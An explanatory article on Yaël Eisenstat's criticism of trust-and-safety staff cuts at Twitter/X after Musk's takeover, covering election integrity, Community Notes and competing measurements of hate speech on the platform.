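# Yaël Eisenstat on trust-and-safety cuts and X under Elon Musk

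## The staff cuts of 2022 and 2023 and the two views of them

Yaël Eisenstat is an American technology-policy specialist who has argued that social media companies left users and elections less protected when they cut their safety staff. The main case is Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023. Eisenstat spent 13 years in public service as an intelligence officer, a diplomat and a White House adviser. She told DWT's *Project W* (2023), a law firm's programme for start-up founders, that she had led counter-extremism work mainly in East Africa, where she wanted to know how to influence people before they became radicalised. Facebook hired her in 2018 to run election-integrity work for political advertising. She says she left after six months and then spoke openly about the company's inability to secure elections. In October 2022 she joined the Anti-Defamation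 League (ADL), a US organisation that has fought antisemitism and other hatred since 1913. Until January 2024 she headed its Center for Technology and Society, which studies online hate and presses technology companies and lawmakers to act on it. *Yaël Eisenstat*, her author page at the law and policy journal Just Security, lists her as Director of Policy and Impact at the Cybersafety Research Center at New York University.

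### What trust-and-safety staff do

Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff, rules and tools a platform uses to limit abuse, fraud, threats and manipulation. Users notice the part called content moderation, which is deciding whether to remove, label, restrict or leave up particular posts and accounts. Much of the work happens before or after those decisions, in other departments, which makes the cuts hard to count.

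Suppose a week before a US presidential or midterm election, which is always on a Tuesday, someone posts that supporters of one party should vote on Wednesday. A policy team has already written the rule against false information about when and how to vote, with examples for reviewers. Engineers have built a classifier, a program that scores each new post by how likely it is to break a rule, and a high score sends the post to a review queue. If the classifier misses the post, a user or a trusted flagger may report it. A trusted flagger is an outside organisation whose reports the platform has agreed to prioritise.

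A front-line moderator, often a contractor, then compares the post with the rule. Even a post that looks as easy to judge as this one might be a joke, or might refer to a local election that really is on a Wednesday. In doubtful cases the moderator passes the post to specialists in elections or misinformation, who know the voting rules and can check with officials. Investigators may also check whether the account belongs to a foreign state's network. The platform can then remove the post, label it, or cut its reach (how many times people see it). At Twitter, a curation team also worked to counter misinformation. If the author objects, an appeals team reviews the decision. If many similar posts slipped through, the policy team and the engineers revise the rule and the classifier.

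Cutting moderators quickly lengthens the review queue, but the effects of cutting engineers or policy staff may not show for months, until people who want to mislead voters have found wording that the classifier doesn't catch. A former safety employee of Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, similarly told Duffy (2023), in *Tech layoffs are hitting ethics and safety teams*, that staff there had begun to anticipate problems and rewrite policies in advance, and that outsourced reviewers and automated tools are less useful for this work.

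### The cuts at Twitter

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, when the company had about 7,500 employees. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* that the company emailed employees on Thursday 3 November to say they would learn the next day whether they still had jobs. About half lost their jobs, four days before the US midterm elections.

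Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of safety, gave the first figure for safety staff alone. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’* (2022), Roth wrote that the layoffs had cut about 15% of the trust-and-safety organisation, compared with about 50% of the company, and had affected front-line moderators least. There is no particular reason to doubt the 15%, but it covers only one department. Twitter had also cut the entire curation team, many engineers who dealt with safety problems, and numerous people in policy and communications. Counting the cuts by function rather than by department would give a higher figure, though Engadget did not provide one.

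Roth's figure was out of date within a week. Roth resigned on 10 November, and that weekend Twitter dropped some 4,400 of its roughly 5,500 contract workers, according to the technology journalist Casey Newton. They included moderators but also people in quite different jobs. Musk then told the remaining employees to commit to "hardcore" work or leave with severance, and many left. In early December, Frenkel and Conger (2022) reported in *Hate Speech’s Rise on Twitter Is Unprecedented, Researchers Find* that more than half the staff had gone, including people who had worked against harassment, foreign interference and disinformation.

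On 12 December Twitter also closed its Trust and Safety Council, a group of about 100 outside civil-rights, child-safety and other organisations that had advised the company since 2016. Members learned of the closure by email shortly before a scheduled meeting. They were volunteers with no enforcement role, so counts of staff cuts do not include them, but the council had given outside groups a regular way to warn the company about a policy.

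Twitter made more cuts on Friday 6 January 2023. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reports that at least a dozen people in the Dublin and Singapore offices lost their jobs, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region, and that the cuts affected the teams for misinformation policy, global appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, who had succeeded Roth, confirmed the layoffs but disputed part of that description. She said Twitter had merged teams that had two leaders, dropped roles that handled too little volume, and added staff in appeals. Although these cuts were far smaller than the thousands made in November, a dozen people can be most of those in a regional office who know a given country's politics and languages.

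By then roughly 5,000 of the original 7,500 employees had left. At least 200 more left in February, which brought the workforce below 2,000, and in April Musk put it at 1,500. Published percentages differ slightly because Musk's own starting figure was about 7,800. In September 2023, X cut more staff from the team that worked on elections.

The best figures for safety staff came out only in January 2024, when Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published answers it had legally compelled X to give. Between the takeover and the end of May 2023, the number of trust-and-safety staff worldwide, including contractors, fell by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of contract moderators fell by only about 12%, from 2,613 to 2,305. The number of engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55, an 80% loss that also appears in the Shorenstein Center's *Information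 quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*, a guide for voters from a Harvard research centre.

Most of the people who read reported posts stayed at Twitter, but most of the engineers who built their tools left. Both of the popular accounts are therefore wrong. Twitter did not fire nearly all its safety staff, as the 80% cut to the whole company might suggest, but the losses went beyond Roth's 15%.

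### Meta, Google and Amazon

Other large companies cut staff in the same months, but the data on their safety cuts is much poorer. Fortune (2023) gives company-wide totals of 21,000 jobs at Meta, around 12,000 at Google and 27,000 at Amazon. These totals cover every kind of work, but many accounts treat them as if they measured safety cuts. The Shorenstein Center guide, for instance, attributes "severely diminished" safety teams to more than 40,000 layoffs at Meta, X and Google. That is roughly the number of jobs the three companies cut in total, and the number in safety is missing.

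A Meta spokesperson declined to tell KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, how many trust-and-safety staff the company had laid off, but said that over 40,000 people still worked on safety and security. Without a matching figure for the year before, it is unclear whether that total had fallen. The layoffs did reach staff in site security, privacy and integrity, according to Shacknews' *Meta's latest cuts include security & moderation layoffs* (2023), and Meta dropped a fact-checking tool that it had been testing. Duffy reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the cuts as a return to "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", and those other roles include most policy and election specialists.

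The clearest case at Google is Jigsaw, a unit that builds tools against online hate and disinformation. Life After Hate, a US charity that helps people leave violent extremist groups, says Jigsaw lost at least a third of its staff. Jigsaw is small and does not review posts on YouTube, so the cut affected research and tools. Twitch laid off some of the staff who worked on safety and the responsible use of AI. Former employees told Duffy that the company had paid for more outsourced help with handling reports shortly before the layoffs. One doubted that this would be enough for live video, which no one can check before viewers see it.

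It is uncertain how far Twitter's cuts led to those at other companies. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group critical of the industry, told Duffy that Twitter's first move "provided cover" for the others. Musk also said he had heard from other chief executives who felt emboldened, and the investor Keith Rabois said in March 2023 that competitors were watching Twitter to judge where to cut. The timing somewhat weakens this explanation, because Meta announced its first 11,000 redundancies on 9 November 2022, five days after Twitter's, and a company does not plan a layoff of that size in five days. Twitter's example probably had more influence on later cuts and on which teams companies considered dispensable. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes Zuckerberg as following Musk on moderation, but more cautiously and on a smaller scale.

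Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, suggested to Duffy that companies also made the cuts because executives had spent years building these teams, had received only more criticism, and had begun to question whether the investment was worth it.

### Musk's case and Eisenstat's

The two sides' stated positions were closer than their language suggests. On 30 November 2022, Twitter told users and advertisers that none of its policies had changed and that its safety team was still "strong and well-resourced". Musk and Eisenstat disagreed about how many people it takes to enforce such policies, and whether the earlier enforcement had been worthwhile.

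Musk's most pressing reason was money. He told the BBC in April 2023 that after the takeover, yearly revenue fell from $4.5 billion to $3 billion while expenses rose from $4.5 billion to $6 billion. That left a gap of $3 billion a year with $1 billion in the bank, enough to last four months. Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk defends jobs bloodbath at Twitter*, points out that the purchase itself had added about $1.5 billion a year in interest, equal to the whole rise in expenses. Musk conceded that the acquisition was a major cause of the shortfall. But a company with four months of cash has to cut deeply no matter who caused the shortage, and if it fails, its content moderation ends too.

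Musk also thought that the old workforce had been too large for what it produced. He told the television host Tucker Carlson that Twitter was "a group text service at scale" and had needed a year to add an edit button that mostly did not work, in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Twitter had many employees but little product development*. His complaint about headcount was partly about censorship. According to The Independent's *Tucker Carlson laughs at people being laid off in Elon Musk interview*, he said that a company that did not want to be an "activist organisation" and did not care much about censoring people could let many employees go. In UnHerd's (2023) summary of the interview, Musk called free speech "the bedrock of a functioning democracy" and said the previous managers had cared about little except suppressing it. On this view, some of the staff who lost their jobs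 had done harm by silencing lawful opinions. Twitter's replacement was a policy it called freedom of speech but not freedom of reach, under which it would, where appropriate, make a rule-breaking post harder to find instead of deleting it. Automated systems can do more of that work, since a mistaken demotion harms the author less than a mistaken deletion.

For plain errors of fact Musk put great hope in Community Notes, a feature that Twitter had begun testing in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's. A simple majority does not decide which notes appear, because the larger political camp would then win every time. The program instead models each rating as a sum:

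rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all of these terms from past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the product in brackets accounts for their approval and the helpfulness term stays low. If people who usually disagree both like it, shared viewpoint cannot explain their approval, so the helpfulness term rises. Above a threshold of about 0.4, on a scale where a fully helpful rating counts as 1, the note appears to everyone. A correction to the false post about voting on Wednesday would therefore need approval from raters on both sides. The post would stay up, which Musk considered an advantage because readers see both the claim and the correction, and no employee decides what is true.

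Eisenstat met Musk at the start of November 2022, days before the layoffs. A month later she told Frenkel and Conger she had advised that Twitter should keep its existing policies and "dedicate resources to those policies". A rule against false voting information has no effect unless someone notices new phrasing, knows the local election law and decides within hours. In her *Written Statement* (Eisenstat, 2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on behalf of the ADL, she accepted that AI can improve moderation but denied that any single system could serve every election, language and country. She also thought the cuts were badly timed, because companies had "gutted" their safety teams just as generative AI made convincing fakes cheap to produce and while recommendation systems still favoured inflammatory posts.

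Eisenstat also did not think good intentions could replace staff. She told DWT that she had once given a founder a list of five things that would go wrong with his product. He replied that the product would be good because he was a good person. She said everything on the list had since happened in his field. Other founders told her they could not yet afford a trust-and-safety employee. She took the expense seriously and pointed them to free advice, but she held that waiting costs more because a problem is much harder to fix once the product is in use.

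## Whether the cuts weakened the protection of elections

Eisenstat gave her fullest warning in her Senate statement of 3 November 2023, where she said that algorithms that amplify incendiary posts, cheap generative AI and "gutted trust and safety teams" together made a "perfect storm" for elections. In December 2022 she had complained to Frenkel and Conger that Musk did not seem interested in advice from civil-rights groups and was not committed to a transparent process.

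The warning depends on how the three causes interact. Someone who wants to keep people from voting can use generative AI to produce a thousand versions of a false post, with invented photographs or voices. A recommendation system then shows each version to a few people, measures who replies or shares, and gives the most provocative one a much larger audience, so the author doesn't need to know in advance what will work. Safety staff can interrupt this by retraining the classifier on the new wording, or by reviewing the post before it has spread far. With fewer staff, both happen later. If a post gets 1,000 views in its first hour and the hourly number keeps doubling, a reviewer who reaches it after two hours is too late for 3,000 views, and one who reaches it after six hours is too late for 63,000.

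Eisenstat also described a harm known as the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Exposing a fake does not always end discussion of it, either. In October 2023, a video on X appeared to show Jill Biden, then First Lady, denouncing her husband's support for Israel. People quickly identified it as a deepfake, but users across social media discussed it anyway.

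### The advertising plan at Facebook

Before the 2018 midterms, Eisenstat's team at Facebook drew up a plan to keep false information about voting out of political advertisements by scanning them with AI. She considered the plan "absolutely achievable", since facts about how to vote are the least disputable in any election. Senior leaders turned it down, partly on the grounds that it did not "scale globally".

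The objection has some force, because a tool built for US elections needs rebuilding for India or Brazil. But its narrowness would have made it useful. A scanner needs the true closing time to recognise a false one, and US states set their own closing times, registration deadlines and identification rules. Somebody has to collect those rules, keep them current and decide what to do with an ad that is accurate in Ohio and false in Georgia. Ads are also an easy place to start, since there are far fewer of them than posts and the company can check each one before it runs.

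Only Eisenstat's side of this story is public, and she gave only one of the leaders' reasons. The story also complicates her case against the layoffs, because staff can protect an election only if their managers let them act. Facebook had just hired people for this work, but voters still did not get the protection because executives would not approve it.

### X's promises and the cut of September 2023

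Four days before the 2022 midterms, Roth assured Twitter users that election integrity was still a top priority. He had some support from Melissa Ingle, a senior data scientist at Twitter until that November, who wrote programs to detect political misinformation. In Defense One's *Musk Has Reduced Twitter’s Ability to Spot Foreign Disinformation*, she recalled that the outside advisers, data scientists and human moderators were all in place by the midterms. Edward Perez, who had overseen Twitter's civic integrity team until September, was more worried. According to Botros (2022), in *‘I really am concerned’*, he did not know how many of the team's more than 100 members still had jobs, or whether enough people remained to analyse what the automated systems detected.

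In August 2023 X announced that it was "expanding" its safety and elections teams to combat manipulation and fake accounts. About a month later, The Information reported that X was cutting around half of the global team that worked on disinformation and election fraud, according to Marketing Brew's *X lays off half of its election integrity staffers*. That same week the Financial Times published a profile in which Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, repeated the promise to expand. Researchers also noticed that X had removed a feature for reporting political misinformation.

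Musk confirmed the cut and defended it by saying that the team had itself been undermining election integrity. His wider complaint about censorship, applied to elections, was that staff who decide which claims about a vote may circulate are influencing the vote. Twitter did intervene after Donald Trump called the 2020 election "rigged". Roth oversaw a response in which the company labelled some of Trump's posts and stopped users from liking or retweeting them, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Threat to the Election Posed by Elon Musk's X* (2024).

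Roth replied that much of the work had little to do with anyone's opinions. He told Benson, in *Yoel Roth on Elon Musk gutting Twitter's election integrity team*, that election teams often dealt with fake accounts, such as those run by a Russian troll farm, and that Twitter had never treated false statements about a candidate's positions as misinformation. It did prohibit claims that could frighten people away from voting, such as a false report of immigration officers patrolling a polling place in Arizona. This answers much of Musk's objection, but not all of it, because Roth also wanted platforms to act against false claims about the security of postal voting, an issue that bitterly divided the parties.

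### The loss of capacity

Within weeks of the first layoffs, Meta found accounts on its platforms that belonged to Russian and Chinese state-backed influence campaigns, and its staff tried to alert Twitter. The two companies often exchanged warnings because such campaigns typically linked fake accounts on Facebook to others on Twitter. Two members of Meta's security team told Frenkel and Conger that this time the emails bounced or went unanswered. The employees spoke anonymously and described a single episode, and Twitter may have fixed the problem later. Still, their account is better evidence of lost capacity than any headcount, because it describes a specific safeguard that had stopped working.

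Ingle told Defense One that Twitter had laid off all three data scientists who worked on disinformation algorithms, about 60% of the 550 employees in trust and safety, and 80% of human reviewers. The figure for reviewers is hard to reconcile with the 12% fall that X later had to report to Australia's regulator. The loss of the three specialists is easier to believe, since X also reported losing most of its safety engineers. It probably also mattered more than the loss of reviewers, because users posted about 30 million tweets an hour by Ingle's estimate, far more than people could read, and moderators depended on algorithms to find the suspicious ones. Her models remained after she left, but they needed constant updating.

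X lost a different kind of knowledge in the 2023 cut. Roth told Benson that one employee, hired early on, had "single-handedly supported major global elections" and that this person's entire team was now gone. The Information reported a loss of only half, perhaps because it and Roth were counting different groups. Roth did not think new recruits or contractors could replace such people, because they would not know which governments were likely to interfere or how.

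X could still act against foreign accounts. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* records that X suspended nearly 1,000 fake Russian accounts in mid-2024. However, the US Justice Department had identified those accounts, so the suspensions are evidence that X would act on a list but give little indication of whether its remaining staff could have found the network themselves.

Other companies changed their rules less than their means of enforcing them. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, compared YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta in July 2023 and found most election policies unchanged since the 2022 midterms but enforcement inconsistent. YouTube, however, had just stopped removing videos that promoted election falsehoods. A year later the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, compared six platforms on their policies,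 staffing and transparency. ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness* (2024) notes that Meta and X had reportedly cut election staff, and that platforms were reluctant to disclose how many they had. Several told ISD that they had election "working groups". One of the researchers told Hendrix (2024), in *Assessing Platform Preparedness for the 2024 US Election*, that this suggested the platforms had no permanent, dedicated teams. TikTok, under heavy political scrutiny in the US, appeared to be doing the most.

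### False claims in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 elections

Showing that users saw more false claims after the cuts would take more than evidence of lost capacity. A study would have to count the same kinds of claims before and after the cuts, preferably also on a platform that had made no cuts. Twitter used to be the easiest place to do this, because nearly everything on it was public and researchers could collect posts in bulk. Soon after the takeover, Musk made that access prohibitively expensive, and Roth told Benson that it was no longer possible to understand elections on the platform systematically.

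The 2022 midterms were a weak test of the cuts, partly because voting came too soon after the layoffs for existing classifiers to become outdated. The security company Mandiant found that groups linked to Russia, China and Iran had all tried to influence Americans, but its head of intelligence analysis told Defense One that midterm operations had never been as strong as those in presidential years. Some groups cared more about appearing to have had an effect than about changing the result.

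In their interview with Hendrix, the ISD researchers described a more direct check for 2024. They looked at whether platforms had acted on AI-generated posts that the press had already widely debunked. These should have been the easiest cases, but platforms were still failing to identify and remove them. The researchers did not run the same check in 2020, so the failure can't be attributed to the layoffs. The generative AI part of Eisenstat's warning also looked premature after the 2024 election. In November 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, acknowledged that some commentators who had expected a wave of AI disinformation were relieved, but it advised them not to relax too soon.

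Better numbers are available for the 2026 midterms, mostly from NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. By 19 October, it had recorded 382 appearances of 27 false election claims on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). About 210 of the appearances (55%) were on X, and 14 of the claims had started there. A week later, the totals were 432 appearances and 32 claims, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). NewsGuard counts only claims it has chosen to track, so its figures show where those claims appeared but not what share of election posts were false. There is no matching count from before 2022.

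NewsGuard also tested Community Notes, the system X now relied on. It found notes on only 13 of the posts it identified as advancing false claims about the midterms, leaving 93.1% without a correction, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). If both figures describe the same set, the sample was 188 or 189 posts. Musk himself had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of his posts carried a note. Another post alleged that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Most voters in both states need no ID, but officials may ask some first-time voters for it, so a moderator could not have settled the claim with one rule for the whole country.

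There is also good evidence in Musk's favour. A study in Nature Communications followed 237,180 repost cascades between October 2022 and June 2024. According to EconoTimes, a note reduced a post's later spread by 61.2% on average, but notes reduced total engagement across the system by only 14.9%. The second figure is probably lower because a note can't undo the spread that came before it. The effect was smaller for political posts and well-known accounts, which matter most in an election.

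Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, found a further obstacle when she built an AI program to write notes about the midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the Los Angeles mayoral count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. It began with screenshots of the Associated Press website while the agency was updating its totals. The agency, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the rumour, and both people and AI programs submitted notes, but none won enough agreement across political camps to appear. Twitter's old curation team could publish a correction without waiting for agreement, though many of the people who most needed it would not have trusted it. X's notes are more credible when they appear, but they are slower and often don't appear on the most partisan claims.

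On election day, a ballot-scanning fault in Westchester County, New York, delayed the count and set off baseless theories that Democrats were suppressing Republican votes. In Fulton County, Georgia, some voters received false text messages about changes to polling places, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026). Better-staffed platforms could have answered the theories about the count sooner, but could have done little about the text messages.

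### Whether the cuts changed votes

To show that any of this changed an election, researchers would need to know which voters saw a false claim, and whether they voted differently, or stayed at home more often, than similar people who did not see it. NewsGuard's finding that uncorrected posts drew millions of interactions is far from enough, because many people who share a rumour about fraud already believe it, and others reply only to mock it. In Fulton County, election watchdogs could not even say whether the sender of the texts meant to deceive.

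No study of the 2022, 2024 or 2026 elections has linked the staff cuts to a changed result. Eisenstat's warning could still be right, because much of the damage she feared was to public trust. A rumour can persuade the losing side that officials stole an election even if it changed no votes. Will Oremus of The Atlantic feared this before the midterms. In Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026), he describes X as the place where Trump's supporters looked for examples of voter fraud that could cast doubt on Republican defeats.

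### From false claims to political violence

Eisenstat's later work dealt with what can happen when people stop believing election results. In March 2024 she brought together a group of experts with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, and Daniel Kreiss, a communication scholar at the University of North Carolina. Their report, *Preventing Tech-Fueled Political Violence* (Eisenstat, Hendrix and Kreiss, 2024), came out that May. Its main precedent was the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the spring of 2024, a Brennan Center survey had found that 38% of election officials had experienced violent threats. The report made seven recommendations, including that platforms enforce election rules all year and end exemptions for politicians. It also recommended that they enlarge their election, moderation and counter-extremism teams and make sure that outsourcing did not slow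 their response in a crisis. The other recommendations covered planning for violence, explaining important decisions, working with researchers, and common industry standards.

The history behind the report complicates a simple argument about staffing. Eisenstat and Kreiss had convened a similar group before the 2020 election, when Twitter still had its full election team. Eisenstat, Hendrix and Kreiss (2024) write in *Tech Platforms Must Do More to Avoid Contributing to Potential Political Violence* that platforms largely ignored that group's advice too, and that this helped create the conditions for the Capitol attack. If so, a large team was not enough to prevent the worst outcome so far, though a smaller one might have done worse.

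By June 2026, Eisenstat and Hendrix (2026) were more pessimistic. In *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do*, they wrote that the US was entering the midterms with "fewer protections than we've had in a decade" and that platforms were unlikely to match even their 2024 preparations. The new working group included Stephen Richer, a former elected recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona (Hendrix 2026, *Nine Things Platforms Could Do Now to Help Blunt Political Violence*). Several of its nine recommendations repeated those of 2024, but the new group put more weight on money and design. It recommended that platforms stop people from making money from election denial or incitement, and temporarily slow the spread of inflammatory posts in a crisis. It also asked platforms to respond faster when officials and election workers report threats.

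Eisenstat and Hendrix drew on a February 2026 report in which CDT found that the major platforms had made "consequential changes" to their moderation policies that would affect what voters saw before the midterms. Meta made the largest of these changes. In January 2025 it switched off many of its automated systems for detecting harmful posts, and it ended its US fact-checking programme the same year. Rehiring the lost staff would not have reversed these changes, because they were changes of policy.

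The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), and politicians of both parties were targets. The rise is more striking because the earlier six months included a presidential campaign, when one would expect threats to be high. But Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the researchers themselves pointed to a second cause, which is that Facebook users were also seeing more political content. More political posts bring more comments of every kind, including threats, so part of the increase might have happened under the old rules.

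## Whether hate speech rose on X and enforcement fell

Musk and his critics often measured different things. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful tweets among a million in one week, and 1,500 among two million in a later week. The number of hateful tweets has risen by 50%, but their share of all tweets has fallen by 25%. If each hateful tweet gets 100 views in the first week and 60 in the later one, total views of hateful tweets have fallen by 10%. If Twitter acts on 60% of the rule-breaking tweets that people report in the first week but only 30% in the later one, its enforcement rate has halved. Depending on which figure they cite, people could truthfully describe the platform as more hateful or less hateful.

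ADL researchers, including those in the centre Eisenstat headed, mostly measured the number of hateful tweets and the enforcement rate, while Musk talked about reach. When Eisenstat commented on the ADL's findings in December 2022, she gave Frenkel and Conger her own judgement of Musk, saying he had "emboldened racists, homophobes and antisemites".

### The ADL's first figures

The ADL reported that antisemitic tweets mentioning Jews or Judaism, excluding retweets, rose 61.3% from the two weeks before the takeover to the two weeks after. *Conversations About Jews on Twitter*, by the Indiana University researchers Jikeli and Soemer, reports that ADL staff read 1,100 tweets from the two periods combined and judged 264 of them anti-Jewish. The estimate therefore depends on a few hundred tweets from one turbulent month.

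People were also tweeting about Jews far more than usual. Tweets containing the word "Jews" averaged 23,508 a day from January to September 2022 and 55,862 a day between 1 October and 6 November. On 8 October the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, threatened Jewish people on Twitter. Donald Trump then complained that American Jews did not appreciate him enough, and the basketball player Kyrie Irving shared a link to a film that calls modern Jews impostors. Most of the popular tweets denounced antisemitism, but when the number of tweets about Jews doubles, the number of antisemitic ones will usually rise even if their share stays the same.

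Jikeli and Soemer estimated the share of antisemitic tweets by reading 100 random tweets from 30 October, and judged 18 of them antisemitic. In their earlier yearly samples, the share was between 6.9% and 10.7%. Because they read only 100 tweets, the true share that day could have been anywhere from about 12% to 27%, and they had picked a day of unusually heavy discussion. Still, the share probably rose too, at least for that day.

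The ADL's other early figure was about enforcement. The ADL regularly reported antisemitic tweets to Twitter and tracked its responses, and it told Frenkel and Conger that the share Twitter acted on had fallen from 60% to 30%. Their article does not give the number of tweets used to calculate either percentage.

An earlier ADL test makes the 60% hard to interpret. According to *Twitter’s Failure to Enforce Its Policy Against Antisemitism*, the ADL reported 225 tweets between February and April 2022, before the sale, and Twitter removed 11 of them, or 5%. By 24 May another 48 were gone, in many cases because Twitter had suspended the account. Counting those raises the rate to 26%. Twitter told the ADL that it had made some of the remaining tweets harder to find, and that it did not act on a tweet with only one hateful comment. Twitter's enforcement rate before the sale was therefore 5%, 26%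 or 60%, depending on the tweets and on what counts as action.

### The test of December 2022 to January 2023

The ADL described its methods more fully in its next test. Twitter's API then gave outside programs a random 1% of all tweets for free. Researchers at the Center for Technology and Society ran this sample through the Online Hate Index, a classifier that the ADL had built with the help of Jewish volunteers. Staff read 800 tweets that it scored as very likely to be antisemitic and kept those where they thought the tweet or its author's account broke Twitter's hateful conduct policy. They reported the remaining 292 in weekly batches between 16 December and 19 January through the ADL's trusted flagger account. Twitter removed or otherwise sanctioned 28% on average (about 82 tweets), according to the ADL's *Twitter Not Enforcing Its Policies on Antisemitic Content*.

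Multiplying 292 by 100 would not give the number of antisemitic tweets on Twitter, even though the sample was 1% of the site, because staff read only tweets with high scores and a classifier easily misses coded language. The test also can't show a trend, because the ADL had not run the same test before the sale. The 28% is an enforcement rate for tweets that one organisation found and judged to break the rules, and Twitter might have disagreed about some of them. The ADL also could not see whether Twitter had quietly reduced the reach of the other 72%.

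The rate for ordinary users may well have been lower. In a later test of several platforms, the ADL first reported posts as an ordinary user would, then waited a week and sent those still up to its contacts at the companies, according to its researchers' account of the method. Ordinary reports got the worst response the ADL had ever recorded, and reports through trusted flagger channels did better, according to an ADL press release.

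Even so, the 28% is hard to excuse. Specialists had already checked these tweets, and Twitter had agreed to give them priority review. Some appeared to call for violence against Jews, though Ella Irwin, Twitter's head of trust and safety, had said in January that the company would not tolerate this. Several were still up on 7 March.

### The amnesty for banned accounts

In late November 2022, Musk asked Twitter users whether he should restore suspended accounts that had not broken the law or sent egregious spam. About 72% voted yes, and he announced a general amnesty. ADL's *Extremists, Far Right Figures Exploit Recent Changes to Twitter* points out that bots could have voted and that white supremacist channels on Telegram had urged subscribers to vote.

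The Center for Technology and Society then followed 65 prominent restored accounts, on the left and the right, from 1 February to 8 March 2023. ADL's *Threads of Hate* reported that the account holders rarely posted anything openly antisemitic, but their followers did so more often. The researchers found 60 direct replies, and 127 further replies in the same conversations, that their classifier scored as highly antisemitic. They also collected more than 5,000 antisemitic tweets from 2,173 accounts that followed the 65.

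The ADL concluded that Twitter should review whole conversations, because a well-known account can attract abuse without breaking any rule. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group. Prominent accounts that Twitter had never banned might attract similar replies, and many of the 2,173 followers were probably on Twitter before the amnesty. The ADL called the sample relatively small. It also conceded that two of its example replies did not violate Twitter's policy, so more moderators applying the same rules would have left them up.

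### Musk's figures on reach

Musk announced a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach" on 18 November 2022. He said hateful tweets would be "max deboosted & demonetized", so Twitter would earn no advertising money from them. The penalty applied to individual tweets, not whole accounts. Five days later he announced that hate speech impressions, the number of times hateful tweets appeared on people's screens, were "down by 1/3 from pre-spike levels", according to a timeline in Digital Planet's *Hate Speech on Elon Musk’s Twitter*, a Tufts University analysis.

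If the policy worked as Musk described, his figure and the ADL's could both be right. But he published only a graph, without the numbers behind it or a definition of hate speech. On 2 December he promised to publish impressions every week.

Twitter released more detail in March 2023, from an analysis by Sprinklr, a company that sells customer-management software. Sprinklr searched public English-language tweets from January and February for 300 slurs and found about 550,000 tweets containing at least one. It then used an AI model to assess the context, because people also use slurs to greet friends or to reclaim words used against them. The model classed only about 15% of the tweets as toxic, according to Social Media Today. The Hindu reported that those tweets got 67% fewer impressions each than the other tweets with slurs.

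The 67% figure compares two kinds of tweet in the same two months, so it doesn't measure any change in reach since the takeover. Sprinklr later estimated that impressions between January and May 2023 were 30% lower than before the sale. It also put hate speech at 0.003% of English-language tweets, compared with Twitter's own estimate of 0.012%, according to PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower* (2023). This fourfold difference between the company and its partner shows that estimates depend heavily on how hate speech is defined.

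Outsiders could check very little of this. Twitter had not published the list of slurs, and it acknowledged that Sprinklr's definition was narrower than its own. The analysis did not cover hateful images. A Community Notes volunteer objected, in a note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), that much hate speech contains no slur. A conspiracy theory about Jewish bankers, for instance, would not have entered Sprinklr's sample.

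### Independent measurements

CASM Technology, a company that researches online hate, and the think tank ISD looked for antisemitism without relying on slurs. They applied a combination of more than twenty machine-learning models to English-language tweets from June 2022 to February 2023. The weekly average rose from 6,204 antisemitic tweets before the takeover to 12,762 after it, an increase that Lima (2023) puts at 105% in *Antisemitic tweets soared on Twitter after Musk took over, study finds*.

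When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the models were right 76% of the time. These errors would hardly change the percentage increase if the models made the same mistakes before and after the takeover, but the mistakes may have become more common. After Ye's outburst, many people quoted antisemitic statements to condemn them, and a program can easily mistake a quotation for agreement. This could explain part of the increase, but probably not a doubling that lasted until February.

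ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) also found that about 12% of the antisemitic tweets posted after the takeover were later unavailable, compared with 6% of those posted before. Some users delete their own tweets, but Twitter may well have been removing a larger proportion than before. Even so, the number of antisemitic tweets that stayed up rose by more than 90%, from about 5,800 a week before the takeover to 11,200 after it.

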